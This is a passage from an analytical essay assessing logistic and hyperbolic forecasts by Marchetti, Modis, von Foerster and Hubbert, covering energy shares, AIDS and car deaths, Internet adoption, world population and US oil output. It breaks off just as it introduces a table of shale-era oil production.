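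### Why the shares stopped moving

In a 2000 paper that Devezas and colleagues quote, Smil rejected Marchetti's conclusion that nothing can influence the system. He argued that many forces had reshaped it on a massive scale after 1973, and that substitution had given way to largely stable shares. He listed the worldwide resurgence of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, Japan's slowdown, the Soviet collapse and China's surprising gains in efficiency. These causes have little in common, and nobody could have foreseen them from the shares before 1973.

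Supporters of the model were slow to accept that it had failed. Modis says that they generally dismissed the deviations, expecting them to be reabsorbed soon, and that IIASA, Marchetti's institute, published work as late as 2002 that kept the model unchanged. Devezas and colleagues date the break to the mid-1980s, but Modis sees the first signs in the mid-1960s, before the main forecasts. Using a version of the chart that Marchetti published in 1987, he finds that only oil followed its curve for long.

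Devezas and colleagues tried to save the model by changing the list of competitors. They merged oil and gas into one source, because companies often find, extract and transport them together, and added energy efficiency as a competitor. If the world economy produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as it did in 1960, they divide each fossil fuel's share by 1.5. A fuel with 45% of the market then gets 30%, and efficiency gets the other 15 points. With these changes, the shares keep rising and falling along logistic curves after the 1970s.

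Efficiency did matter, since world output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. But its "share" depends on the starting year and on uncertain estimates of world economic output. It also increases when an economy moves from steelmaking to services, even if no energy technology replaces another. Devezas and colleagues assumed that some new source would grow at the traditional logistic rate in the decades after 2020, so their forecast cannot show that the old pattern will continue.

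Modis concedes that Marchetti's picture is "unquestionably no longer valid". He recalls Fisher and Pry's warning about locked markets, and wonders whether the fifty-year economic cycles known as Kondratieff waves have become less regular. But he mainly argues that Marchetti had the wrong list of competitors, since it left out hydropower and new renewables had since become important. Modis also noticed that coal tended to gain share when oil lost it.

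Modis therefore put coal and oil in one group and natural gas and hydropower in another, and started the data in 1965. He justifies this grouping on the grounds that coal and oil pollute more and environmental concern has grown. He rejects Devezas's grouping because he considers similar extraction methods less important, and he distrusts economic measures of efficiency. But he also says that he looked for combinations that would produce straight lines. A forecaster who can freely group several energy sources and choose the starting date is likely to find a combination that does, so a straight line found this way is weak evidence that the trend will continue.

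### Modis's later forecasts

Modis's forecast using the new grouping soon proved wrong. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, first published in 2019, he put renewables (wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and waste, but not hydropower) at 1.1% of world energy in 2018 and nuclear power at 4.6%. He expected renewables to overtake nuclear power only in the mid-to-late 2030s.

Renewables had probably overtaken nuclear power by 2020. Modis (2022), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, used data up to 2020 to project 43 exajoules from renewables and 26 from nuclear power in 2022. He projected that renewables would grow by about 11% a year over the following three years. Even if they grew somewhat faster before 2022, they would already have been ahead in 2020. The newest statistics credit wind and solar power with less energy but still show renewables ahead, by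 32 exajoules to 31 in 2024 and by 35 to 31 in 2025.

Most of this error came from the starting point. Modis says that the newer data "have been restated in exajoules" and lead to significantly different results, but a change of units cannot alter a share. Converted to exajoules, his 2018 figures for nuclear power and hydropower are close to his 2022 figures, but his figure for renewables is about 6 exajoules, against 43 in 2022. Renewables did not grow sevenfold in four years, since wind and solar power took the decade to 2025 to grow fivefold. The 2019 paper must have left out most renewables.

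The two papers differ enormously in their shares for 2050:

| Source | 2019 forecast | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 56% | 30% |
| Gas and hydropower | 38% | 38% |
| Nuclear | 1% | 4% |
| Renewables | 5% | 28% |

Modis's choice of which source to assign the remainder affected these numbers. In 2019 he assigned it to nuclear power. The two large groups were changing slowly, so the growth of renewables had to come almost entirely from nuclear power's share, which fell to 1%. In the update, he assigned the remainder to renewables. Their 28% share comes from extending the trends of the other sources, mainly the decline of coal and oil, rather than from a curve fitted to renewables.

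The update's forecast for 2025 can now be compared with the outcome, but the figures need an adjustment. Until 2024 the *Statistical Review* counted wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear power as the amount of fossil fuel needed to generate the same electricity. It now counts wind, solar and hydropower as the electricity itself. The Energy Institute puts the average efficiency of thermal power stations at 41%, so a unit of wind or solar electricity counted as about 2.4 units under the older method. The last column roughly applies the older method to the 2025 figures. Coal, oil and gas need no adjustment.

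| Exajoules in 2025 | Forecast | Actual, older method |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 332 | 367 |
| Natural gas | 160 | 151 |
| Nuclear | 27 | about 25 |
| Hydropower | 42 | about 39 |
| Renewables | 59 | about 64 |
| Total | 620 | about 646 |

Renewables came close to the forecast, with about 10% of the total in both columns. Modis also expected solar power to overtake wind after 2024, and in 2025 it did, with 8.7% of the world's electricity against 8.4% for wind. These are successes, though over only five years.

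Coal and oil use was 35 exajoules above Modis's forecast, and it was still growing when he had expected it to fall. He based the decline on data for 2012 to 2020, and the start of the pandemic in the final year may have made the decline look steeper than it was. Total world energy use also seems to have passed 631 exajoules, the top of his 90% range. To reach his figure for 2050, coal and oil use would have to fall by about 1.8% a year from now on, but it rose by 0.7% in 2025.

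Shares can hide this kind of failure because a source can lose share while the world uses more of it. Every major source set a record in 2025. For carbon emissions, the exajoules used matter more than the share.

### Whether policy moves the system

Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought that politics had little effect on the energy mix, because political moods had changed often and drastically for a century while the curves stayed smooth. They doubted that even the jump in oil prices after 1973 would change the rates of substitution. Marchetti hoped his work would discourage politicians from tampering with energy.

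The Energy Institute concludes that the oil shocks of the 1970s permanently changed the path of oil demand. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year from 1973 to 1979. It then fell and took ten years to recover. Governments introduced fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles, and power companies burned less oil. Oil consumption in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan has never returned to its 1979 level.

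Marchetti's model also had oil's share peaking at some point, so slower growth in oil use does not refute it by itself. He and Nakicenovic argued that data up to 1965 were enough to predict the West German peak of 1973. The other energy sources provide stronger evidence against them. Under the model, gas should have taken the share that oil and coal lost, and disturbances should have faded. Instead coal recovered, nuclear power grew and then stalled, and the shares stayed nearly flat for decades.

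The rates of change measured between 1860 and 1974 therefore held only for a period, which a price shock, a reactor accident and the industrialization of China helped to end. Only some of these causes were policy, so the failure of Marchetti's forecast does not prove that governments can choose an energy mix at will. If anything, the flat shares after the 1980s show that the energy system is even harder to shift than he thought. Smil agrees with Marchetti that major energy transitions take many decades, but he thinks long-range energy forecasts are worthless. The evidence favours Smil on whether anyone can predict the course of a transition.

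Smaller systems can change much faster. Pakistan went from 3% solar electricity to 22% in four years, after power prices surged while solar panels became cheap and stayed free of import tax. That rise would take 48 years at the pace Marchetti and Nakicenovic found for the world, and 12 years at the pace they found for oil in West Germany. The European Union sped up its plans after Russia invaded Ukraine, and raised wind and solar power from 19% of its electricity in 2021 to 30% in 2025.

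Modis allows for policy in a way that makes his forecasts hard to test. He says policy makers "will not have a free hand" because they must respond to public concern about the climate as they have in the past, so the trend already includes their actions. As in his other forecasts, he makes an exception only for unprecedented events, such as a major war or working fusion power, and he expects society to undo "ill-conceived" government decisions. But he gives no way to tell beforehand which decisions belong to the trend and which are ill-conceived. He described the role of policy in almost the same words in 2019 and in the update. A government that had treated the 2019 forecast as the most it could achieve would have planned for about a fifth of the renewable share that Modis expected three years later.

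## AIDS deaths, car deaths and Internet users: forecasts of a limit

Modis doubts that governments steer the energy mix because he thinks society regulates itself, mostly unintentionally. In *Prediction*, Modis (1992) likens marketers' good ideas to the sweating and shivering that keep a body at a steady temperature. In his view, marketers only keep sales on an established course, though they believe they are shaping the future. He also holds that the final level of a growth process is an equilibrium, or "invariant", and that societies have thresholds for what they will tolerate.

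Modis applied these ideas to AIDS deaths and car deaths, and he also forecast a limit for Internet use. Neither the share of people online nor the share of deaths due to AIDS can exceed 100%, but he placed both ceilings well below that, so he had to estimate them from the data.

### AIDS in the United States

AIDS deaths were rising steeply when Modis made his forecast. *Mortality Attributable to HIV Infection/AIDS*, a report by the CDC, the US public health agency, counts 100,777 deaths from 1981 through 1990, almost a third of them reported in 1990. Modis fitted a logistic curve to AIDS deaths as a percentage of all deaths, using figures up to 1988. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3%, which it would nearly reach by 1994.

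Modis reports that the later data followed the curve until 1995. Official figures broadly agree, though the AIDS share of all deaths depends on which deaths are counted. For 1994, the CDC gives about 42,000 deaths with HIV as the underlying cause and 48,000 death certificates that mention it. About 2.31 million Americans died each year, according to *Deaths and death rates for the 10 leading causes of death*, a preliminary table for 1995. The share is therefore about 1.8% by the first count and 2.1% by the second.

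This forecast was a success. The 31,196 deaths reported in 1990 were about 1.4% of all deaths, or 60% of Modis's ceiling, so his data from two years earlier probably ended near or before the curve's midpoint. He gave a number and a date, and extending the early exponential growth to 1995 would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

Not all the competing forecasts were alarmist, though Modis recalls them as ranging "from pessimistic to catastrophic". In 1986 the US Public Health Service published projections through 1991, and reported cases were still following them closely when the National Academies Press published *Understanding the Course of the Epidemic*. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, a 1993 essay, describes how investigators had tried to "extend the curve" with simple statistical models since the epidemic began. Modis did something similar using a curve with a ceiling.

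Modis's explanation for the ceiling is less convincing than his forecast. He attributes it to "subconscious collective concern" and a natural competition among causes of death that protects society's survival. His main evidence is that growth slowed before effective drugs existed. But untreated HIV infection typically takes about ten years to kill, so deaths that levelled off in the mid-1990s largely reflect infections that had levelled off in the mid-1980s. By then many of the people most at risk were changing their behaviour, and blood banks started screening donations in 1985. Fewer uninfected people were also left in the most exposed groups, as happens in many epidemics.

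Much of this was deliberate, though one could call it all self-regulation, and the curve looks the same whichever cause slowed the growth. Competition among causes of death also doesn't explain why the limit should be 2.3% rather than 20%. In South Africa, AIDS caused more than a third of all deaths in the mid-2000s.

The American equilibrium lasted only briefly. The AIDS death rate fell by 47% in 1997, and *U.S. AIDS death rate decreases by nearly half* (1999) attributes the fall to potent new drugs and the government programmes that provided them. New infections seemed to stay constant, which suggests that deaths fell because of treatment rather than a slower spread. HIV killed 14,801 Americans in 1999, according to *HIV-infection deaths per 100,000 population, United States, 1999 and 2004*. That was about 0.6% of all deaths.

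Modis describes this decline as another natural process, a downward S-curve that reflects better medication. According to Publishers Weekly's review, however, his 1992 book predicted that a cure was unlikely until the yearly numbers had fallen fairly dramatically. The new drugs are not a cure, so the prediction was not strictly wrong, but they caused the decline rather than following it.

### Car deaths

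In the United States, deaths from car accidents rose to about 24 per 100,000 people a year by the mid-1920s. They then fluctuated around that level for some sixty years, while the number of cars, speed limits and safety technology changed enormously. Marchetti and Modis concluded that American society had settled on a death rate it would tolerate. They argued that the public demands more safety when deaths rise above this rate, and governments relax the rules when deaths fall below it. Modis quotes a RAND analyst who wrote in 1958 that there was, in effect, a "desirable level of automobile accidents", because people value the benefits of cars more than avoiding those accidents.

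On this view, individual reformers make little difference. Ralph Nader campaigned for safer cars in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* in the 1960s, when deaths were at a peak. Modis calls such campaigners "unwitting agents" of the balance and says that if Nader had not raised the alarm, someone else would have.

Sixty years of rough stability is striking, and some feedback of this kind probably exists. The late-1960s peak led to laws that made seat belts mandatory. But the death rate is the miles driven per person multiplied by the deaths per mile. If people drive twice as far and each mile becomes half as dangerous, the rate stays at 24 even if nobody is aiming for it. Marchetti and Modis preferred deaths per inhabitant to measures such as accidents per mile or per car because they thought society feels the total harm. That argument is reasonable, but it led them to the measure that happened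 to be flat, whereas deaths per mile had been falling for decades.

Modis's chart ends in 1980, and he acknowledges in the caption that deaths declined afterwards. He attributes the decline to travellers replacing the car with other means of transport, "in particular the airplane". By the early 2010s the rate was around 11 per 100,000, less than half of the supposed equilibrium. But Americans drove roughly 40% more vehicle miles per person in 2015 than in 1980, so each mile had become much safer, which air travel cannot explain.

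Modis could probably have reconciled almost any outcome with the equilibrium. He could read a steady rate as confirmation, a rise as a fluctuation that would provoke a correction, and a long fall as a sign that people were giving up cars. If he had predicted in 1980 that the rate would stay between 18 and 30 for the next thirty years, the forecast would have failed by the early 1990s. A defender could plausibly answer that the tolerated level fell because Americans became less willing to accept deaths on the road, but then 24 was never an invariant, and the theory offers no way to predict the next level.

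Marchetti was at least as flexible. Modis recalls him telling admirers at a 1989 conference that people die only when they have exhausted their creativity, and that "There are no accidents". Modis brought up the poet Shelley, who drowned at 29 and, according to Modis's curve, had written only half of his potential poems. Marchetti did not argue and was willing to allow exceptions.

### Internet users

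Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, put the share of people online at 68% in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He found growth slowing everywhere and declared the boom over. He expected no significant growth outside the rich countries for "a couple of decades".

In his 2012 chapter, he wrote that Internet use had already reached its limit of 72% in the United States, would not rise much above its current 67% in the European Union, and would go from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in the rest of the world in ten years. He credits these figures to the 2005 article, but the starting levels are clearly from after it was published. The World Economic Forum's *This is the staggering amount of people using the internet* (2019) puts Europe at two thirds about a decade earlier, so the ten years probably ran until about 2019. If so, the share in the rest of the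 world had more than doubled within a few years of the 2005 article, which said growth there would have to wait.

All three ceilings were premature. Internet use in Europe had reached four fifths by about 2018, above both its own ceiling of 67% and the American ceiling of 72%, and use has since passed 90% in both the United States and the European Union. Modis had attributed the gap between the two ceilings to lifestyle, noting that Europeans own fewer cars and never went to the moon.

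A rough calculation is enough for the rest of the world. There were 3.2 billion Internet users in 2015, according to *Inside the Internet's staggering growth* (Gopal, 2015). Even if all of the roughly 830 million people in the United States and the European Union had been online, the other 2.4 billion users would have been 36% of the population elsewhere. The same calculation gives at least 49% in early 2019 and around 70% in 2025, when there were about 6 billion users.

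Modis expected a second wave of growth. He thought it unreasonable to assume that Internet use in Africa, China and India would stay low forever, but they first needed infrastructure, education and better living standards. In his theory of successive S-curves, periods of fast and slow growth last about equally long. Since the Internet had grown rapidly for a decade, he expected a decade of slow growth before the next curve began.

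Some evidence seemed to support him. The World Economic Forum's *Why is internet growth slowing down?* (2016) found that yearly growth in internet users fell from over 70% in 1996 to under 10% in 2015. It called the slowdown puzzling because less than half of the world was online, whereas mobile phone growth had slowed in the same way as adoption approached 100%.

The number of users added each year was still rising even as the percentage growth rate fell. The world gained around 180 million users a year between 2000 and 2009. *The Internet's history has just begun* (Roser, 2018) gives the share of people online as 39.8% in 2014 and 47.8% in 2016, or more than 300 million new users a year. *Internet users surge to almost 3 billion worldwide* (Luckerson, 2014) reported that the number of users in developing countries doubled in the five years to 2014. The growth that Modis had expected in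 a later wave came during the decade he had forecast to be slow. In Africa, the number of users grew fivefold in the decade to 2019, and much of that growth came from smartphones, which did not need the wired networks of the first boom.

### How to judge the record

Modis checked his old forecasts in follow-ups to his 1992 book, published ten and twenty years later. The Innovation Show's *An S-Shaped Adventure* describes the second as doing something that forecasters "generally refrain from doing". Modis has admitted that later data invalidated some excellent fits.

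But he chose which forecasts to report, and he had many to choose from. By 2007, Modis had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits, at two or three a day for 22 years. If only one in a hundred had led to an accurate forecast, he would still have had at least 150 successes to write about. Most of these fits were never published forecasts, so the figure doesn't measure his actual success rate, but it does make a handful of good examples weak evidence. One of them, which he calls "a showcase", concerns the VAX 11/750, a minicomputer made by his employer. In 1985 he concluded from 28 quarterly sales figures that its sales were nearing their end. Most of the marketers disagreed, but sales over the next three years matched his conclusion.

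A complete list would also include the energy shares that left their predicted paths and the microchip ceiling Modis expected by the late 2020s. Some items could not be scored. For instance, he calculated that about fifteen expeditions to the West, plus or minus three, had failed before Columbus, starting around 1340, but no record exists to check the estimate against.

Outsiders have compared at least one of his forecasts with the outcome. Zhang, Golden and Wasil (2024), in *Statistical Framework*, report that his 1988 curve predicted about 235 Nobel prizes for the United States by the end of 2002, when the actual number was 270. Golden had co-written an earlier critique of the forecast, so he was not entirely disinterested, but the numbers are easy to check.

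On these figures the forecast was 13% too low, but this understates the error because the total includes all the prizes that the country had won before he made the forecast. If it already had 180, for example, he would have predicted 55 more when the true number was 90, which is almost 40% too low. The curve also implied that American prizes would become rarer. In 2011 Modis fitted a different model, in which the United States could expect to win about half of all future prizes.

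A forecast should also do better than a simple trend. The AIDS forecast did much better than an exponential. The equilibrium forecast for car deaths amounted to predicting no change, so it could not do better than that simple rule, and it was wrong. The Internet forecast did worse than a straight line. The world had about 400 million users in 2000 and 2 billion in 2009. A line through those two points reaches 3.8 billion in 2019, when the actual number was 4.2 billion. Modis's three ceilings together allow only about 2.8 billion.

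Mullins, in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, describes earlier reviews of technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, which found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. The same reviews found that forecasts made with quantitative information were more accurate than others, which counts in favour of fitting curves to data. But that finding doesn't help a forecaster choose which curve to fit, and for Internet users a curve with a ceiling was the wrong choice.

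## World population: an acceleration that did end

World population is a better case for the S-curve analysts than Internet use was. It has no natural maximum such as 100% of a market, and its growth accelerated for about two thousand years. By 1960, a simple formula that matched this history gave an infinite population within a lifetime, but the acceleration then stopped.

### The doomsday equation

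In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) asked how a population's growth rate depends on its size. They accepted that the logistic equation, in which crowding slows growth, fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. But they argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at feeding and protecting itself, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

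Logistic forecasts of human population also had a poor record. In the 1930s, the American biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Sophia Gould fitted a logistic curve to world population and estimated a ceiling of about 2.6 billion, which the world passed in the early 1950s.

In the simplest version of von Foerster's model, the growth rate is proportional to the population, N:

dN/dt = N²/K.

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at the date t₀. Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and chose the constants that fitted them best. They also let the data set an exponent:

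N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the simple version is almost exact. The formula typically differed from the data by only 7%. On this curve, the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The original paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way. Rocha (2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says that he wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did. The formula therefore forecast what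 would happen if growth continued as before.

The hyperbola had passed a test that looks demanding. The three authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. A logistic fit fails this kind of test if it always puts the midpoint close to the present. Although the hyperbola had passed the test for a thousand years, it proved wrong within a decade.

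### When the formula failed

The table compares the formula with what happened. Its growth rates follow from the same equation.

| | 1975 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, formula | 3.6 billion | 6.9 billion | 26.6 billion |
| Population, actual | 4.1 billion | 6.2 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Yearly growth, formula | 1.9% | 3.7% | 14% |
| Yearly growth, actual | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

For October 2025, the formula gives about 166 billion people. The actual number was 8.25 billion, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which uses United Nations data.

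The break did not show in the population totals for a long time. In 1975 there were more people than the formula implied, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. But the formula required the percentage growth rate to keep rising, and Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year.

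This explains why writers disagree about when the equation failed. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says it stopped working in 1961. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, finds a close fit up to the early 1970s, and Shendruk considers it right until the 1990s. Korotayev uses a simplified version, 215 billion/(2027 − t), which gives the correct 4.1 billion for 1975 but 8.0 billion for 2000, far too high. Von Foerster's original constants give a lower curve, so the real population started above it and fell below it only in the mid-1990s.

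In 1960 the break in the curve had not happened yet, and the data showed no sign of it. Anyone who compared totals in the 1970s or 1980s would have concluded that the formula's estimates were slightly too low. The falling growth rate was a better signal, but at first it was only a few years' change in a pattern that had lasted for centuries. The number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990, a quarter of a century after the percentage rate peaked. It exceeded 90 million then and is now about 69 million.

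Biological limits meant that the formula would eventually fail. Alexander notes that women can have only so many children, however rich a society becomes. Hardly any country has sustained natural growth of much more than 4% a year, and the formula required faster growth than that from about 2002. A careful forecaster in 1960 could therefore have given about 2002 as the latest possible date for the formula to fail. But growth peaked some forty years earlier, at about half of the biological maximum.

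Postponing the doomsday can also keep the hyperbola close to the data. In the interactive version of the model in *End of the world in 2026?*, a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 still give a reasonable fit. On that curve, however, the population would now be growing by about 1.6% a year, twice the actual rate, and the rate would be rising. Forecasters can keep a hyperbola after many failed forecasts by adjusting its date, just as they can keep a logistic curve by adjusting its ceiling.

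### Why births fell

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that technology would keep everyone fed, so future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They calculated that the world would have to cut its birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, to hold the population steady. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families.

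The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk. Modis notes that only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, legislated nationwide birth control. He thinks births fell mainly because rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, Turner (2025) links low fertility to prosperity and women's education, and describes the pattern as consistent over half a century. Contraception also lowered births, as did better child survival, since parents no longer needed many births to be confident that some children would reach adulthood. Cohen faults von Foerster for not accounting for people choosing smaller families.

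Modis counts this as another case of society regulating itself subconsciously. The explanation is more plausible here than for car deaths, because a couple who want two children are not trying to stabilize the world's population. But couples usually decide the size of their own family consciously, and researchers can observe the causes of that decision directly in incomes, schooling and access to contraception.

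Human population growth slowed, as S-curve analysts would expect, but for a different reason than the logistic equation assumes. In that equation, growth slows because of competition for a limited resource, as with rabbits in a fenced field. Human population growth slowed while food and income per person were rising, and it slowed first in the richest countries. The level at which the population settles may therefore be unrelated to how many people the Earth can feed.

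A forecaster in 1960 could have learned more from birth rates than from the population curve. Birth rates had been falling in Europe since the nineteenth century, and some demographers already expected poorer countries to follow as they developed. They could not have said in which year the acceleration would end, but they had a reason to expect that it would, which no curve fitted to the world total could provide.

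### Ceilings from 9 billion to 1.75 trillion

Modis fitted a logistic curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and found a ceiling near 9 billion. He had to add a constant base level because a logistic curve alone cannot reproduce the rising percentage growth rate of the first half of the twentieth century. By 2009 the world had 6.9 billion people, about three quarters of the fitted ceiling, so this fit was much safer than one made early in the growth.

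A ceiling of 9 billion is probably too low for an S-curve of world population. A curve with that ceiling, a base of 1.5 billion and a midpoint in 1989 closely matches the population in 1900, 1950 and 2009. But for late 2025 it gives a population of about 7.9 billion, rising by some 46 million a year, while the actual population was 8.25 billion and rising by 69 million. At the actual pace, the population would pass 9 billion in about 2036.

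In his 2026 paper, Modis uses data since 1950 to project a population of around 9 billion by 2040, "approaching stabilization". The figure is reasonable for 2040, since adding 69 million people a year to today's population gives 9.2 billion. But he also finds that yearly growth peaked in 1997, when the world had about 5.9 billion people. On a logistic curve without a base level, growth peaks at half the ceiling, so the ceiling would be nearly 12 billion. Such a curve fits the record well, passing through 2.5 billion in 1950 and 8.1 billion in 2025, and it reaches 9.1 billion in 2040. If Modis used a curve of this kind, the population would still grow by almost 3 billion after 2040.

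The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It bases its projection on births and deaths rather than a fitted curve. It has also lowered its figure for 2100 by 700 million in a decade, so the final peak may be closer to Modis's first ceiling than it now appears. In a press release, *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie suggests that the population could peak at 8.9 billion by 2053. If the population declined after peaking, none of these outcomes would be a true S-curve. One in four people already lives in a country whose population has peaked.

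The choice of time window matters far more than these differences. In his 2012 chapter, Modis also fitted a logistic curve to the years 0 to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which the world would reach by 2700. He gives an uncertainty of 75% either way at a 90% confidence level, or a range of about 440 billion to 3.1 trillion. He used data at fifty-year intervals, which don't show the slowdown of the late twentieth century.

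| Data | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0–2000, at fifty-year intervals | 1,750 billion |
| 1900–2009 | about 9 billion |

Modis acknowledges that a ceiling estimated from the beginning of a curve is very uncertain, and that a forecast for 2700 is more fiction than science. But even the 75% margin seems too narrow. He says the curve has reached 23% of its ceiling, but 6 billion is only about 0.35% of 1.75 trillion. If he took the margin from the look-up tables for 23% penetration, it does not apply. The fit also assumes that the percentage growth rate never rises, but the real rate rose enormously during this period.

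Modis does not dismiss the higher figure, because further S-curves could follow the present one. He cites Marchetti's 1979 estimate of a trillion people, which took account of resources, energy, housing and the environment. Spread evenly over all land, that would be about 7,300 people per square kilometre, denser than London. Marchetti calculated only what was possible, but Modis argues that the world will eventually reach such a number if no fundamental law forbids it, because niches in nature never stay partly filled.

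This undermines his argument that a trend at its "knee" has little growth left. He placed the knee of world population in 1850, when 1.2 billion people were alive. If the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, that was 0.07% of it rather than 8%, and the population could still grow more than a thousandfold from there.

Marchetti's estimate that the Earth could hold a trillion people supports the S-curve analysts in a different way. If he was right, population growth began to slow at less than 1% of the physical limit. Kurzweil argues that computing can keep accelerating because its physical limits are remote. The history of population shows that acceleration can end long before such limits matter, but it gives no reason to think that forecasters can predict the level at which it will end.

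### Did economic acceleration end too?

Alexander argues that the world economy stopped accelerating because population growth stopped accelerating. He credits most of the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. For most of history, the world economy took less and less time to double, and the trend pointed to infinite output in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking.

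The argument depends on a feedback between people and inventions. Suppose each person adds equally to the growth rate of technology, A:

dA/dt = cNA,

where N is the population and c is a constant. This has the same form as Kurzweil's equation for double exponential growth, with people in place of spending on computers. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children, so living standards hardly rose. If N stays proportional to A, then N also grows at the rate cN, and

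dN/dt = cN².

This is von Foerster's equation. The feedback stops once parents no longer have more children when their incomes rise. If the population then levels off, cN becomes constant and technology grows exponentially, without a singularity.

The model explains in one step why population and output accelerated together, and why both could stop accelerating at about the same time. But it does not fit the period since 1960 very well. The population has grown from 3 billion to over 8 billion, so according to the equation, technology should now be advancing 2.7 times as fast as in 1960. Instead, world economic growth has fallen from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3%. Alexander suggests that this is because most inventions came from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off earlier, and because new ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Both explanations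 are plausible, but they mean that the slowdown in population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

The long record of economic output is also weaker evidence than it looks. Economists have few direct measurements of ancient output, so they largely estimate it from population and an assumed income close to subsistence. Estimated output is therefore bound to accelerate when population does.

Straus, in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, reports on a study co-written by the economist Andrew Scott, which finds that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP in individual countries in recent years. This does not refute Alexander, because a country with few children can still use inventions from other countries, while the world as a whole has no outside source of inventions. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Modis cites, expects a shrinking population to produce less innovation. Modis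 also claims that population growth leads the growth of complexity by about 25 years.

If the feedback broke because money no longer produced more people, something else that produces inventions could restore it. Alexander points out that industrial machines replaced a great deal of human labour but that "tractors can't invent things". AI systems might, and a richer economy could pay for more of them. Their research would then make the economy richer still. He thinks this could bring back hyperbolic growth even if the systems were not much smarter than people, as long as the computing power available for research grew with the economy. He expects some other bottleneck to stop it eventually.

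In the equation, N would then stand for all researchers, human or artificial, and could grow much faster through manufacturing than through births. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, the number of researchers has to rise quickly just to keep progress steady. Research may also have to wait for experiments, materials or energy that more computing cannot supply. The slowdown in population growth does not show whether these obstacles would be enough to end the acceleration, because it came from parents' decisions about children, and nothing similar limits the number of machines.

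## US oil and solar power: ceilings that were passed

Oil seems better suited to an S-curve than population, because the amount in the ground is practically fixed on a human timescale. In the United States, a forecast of peak output based on this limit came true within fifteen years. Output then fell for almost four decades, as the forecast implied, before rising to new records.

### Hubbert's curve

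M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the forecast to an oil industry meeting in Texas. Hubbert (1956) pointed out in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* that US oil production had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings from the 1903 level of about 100 million barrels would bring production to about 100 billion barrels a year, and no finite resource could support such growth for long.

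Hubbert extended the production curve using two facts. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a chart of yearly production equals the total amount ever produced. A forecaster who knows that total therefore only has to choose the curve's shape.

Hubbert estimated that the US would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total. He raised an existing estimate of 110 billion for oil under land to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, then added 20 billion for offshore oil. Each rectangle on his chart stood for 25 billion barrels, so the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles, and production up to 1955 had already filled two. He drew the rest of the curve by hand and got a peak in about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels delayed the peak only to about 1970, because annual production was already about 2.4 billion barrels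 and still rising.

Production peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. The date matched Hubbert's higher case, but that case put the peak at only 3 billion barrels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. His preferred total of 150 billion barrels gave a date five years too early. Still, he predicted the end of a century of growth while output was rising, and few long-range energy forecasts have done as well.

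The decline was slower than the rise. On a symmetrical curve centred on 1970, output in 1985 would have fallen back to its 1955 level of 2.4 billion barrels. Actual output in 1985 was about 3.3 billion barrels, or 8.97 million a day according to the Department of Energy, partly because of new fields in Alaska. Output fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. By then the country had produced almost 200 billion barrels in all, so it would soon have passed even Hubbert's higher total without any new technology.

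Hubbert later based his curves on the logistic equation, and Modis fitted a logistic curve to cumulative US production. Modis found that monthly output closely followed the logistic's bell-shaped life cycle until about 2008, when cumulative production had reached 80% of the curve's ceiling. This implies a ceiling of roughly 250 billion barrels. The forecast should have been one of the safest in the field, because the resource was finite, there was a century of good data, and the curve was well past its midpoint.

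### What shale drilling changed

Around 2008, companies began to extract large amounts of oil from shale and other dense rock. They drilled sideways along the oil-bearing layer and pumped in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock, which is called hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. The table shows US crude oil output in billions of barrels. The figures from 2020 onward come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

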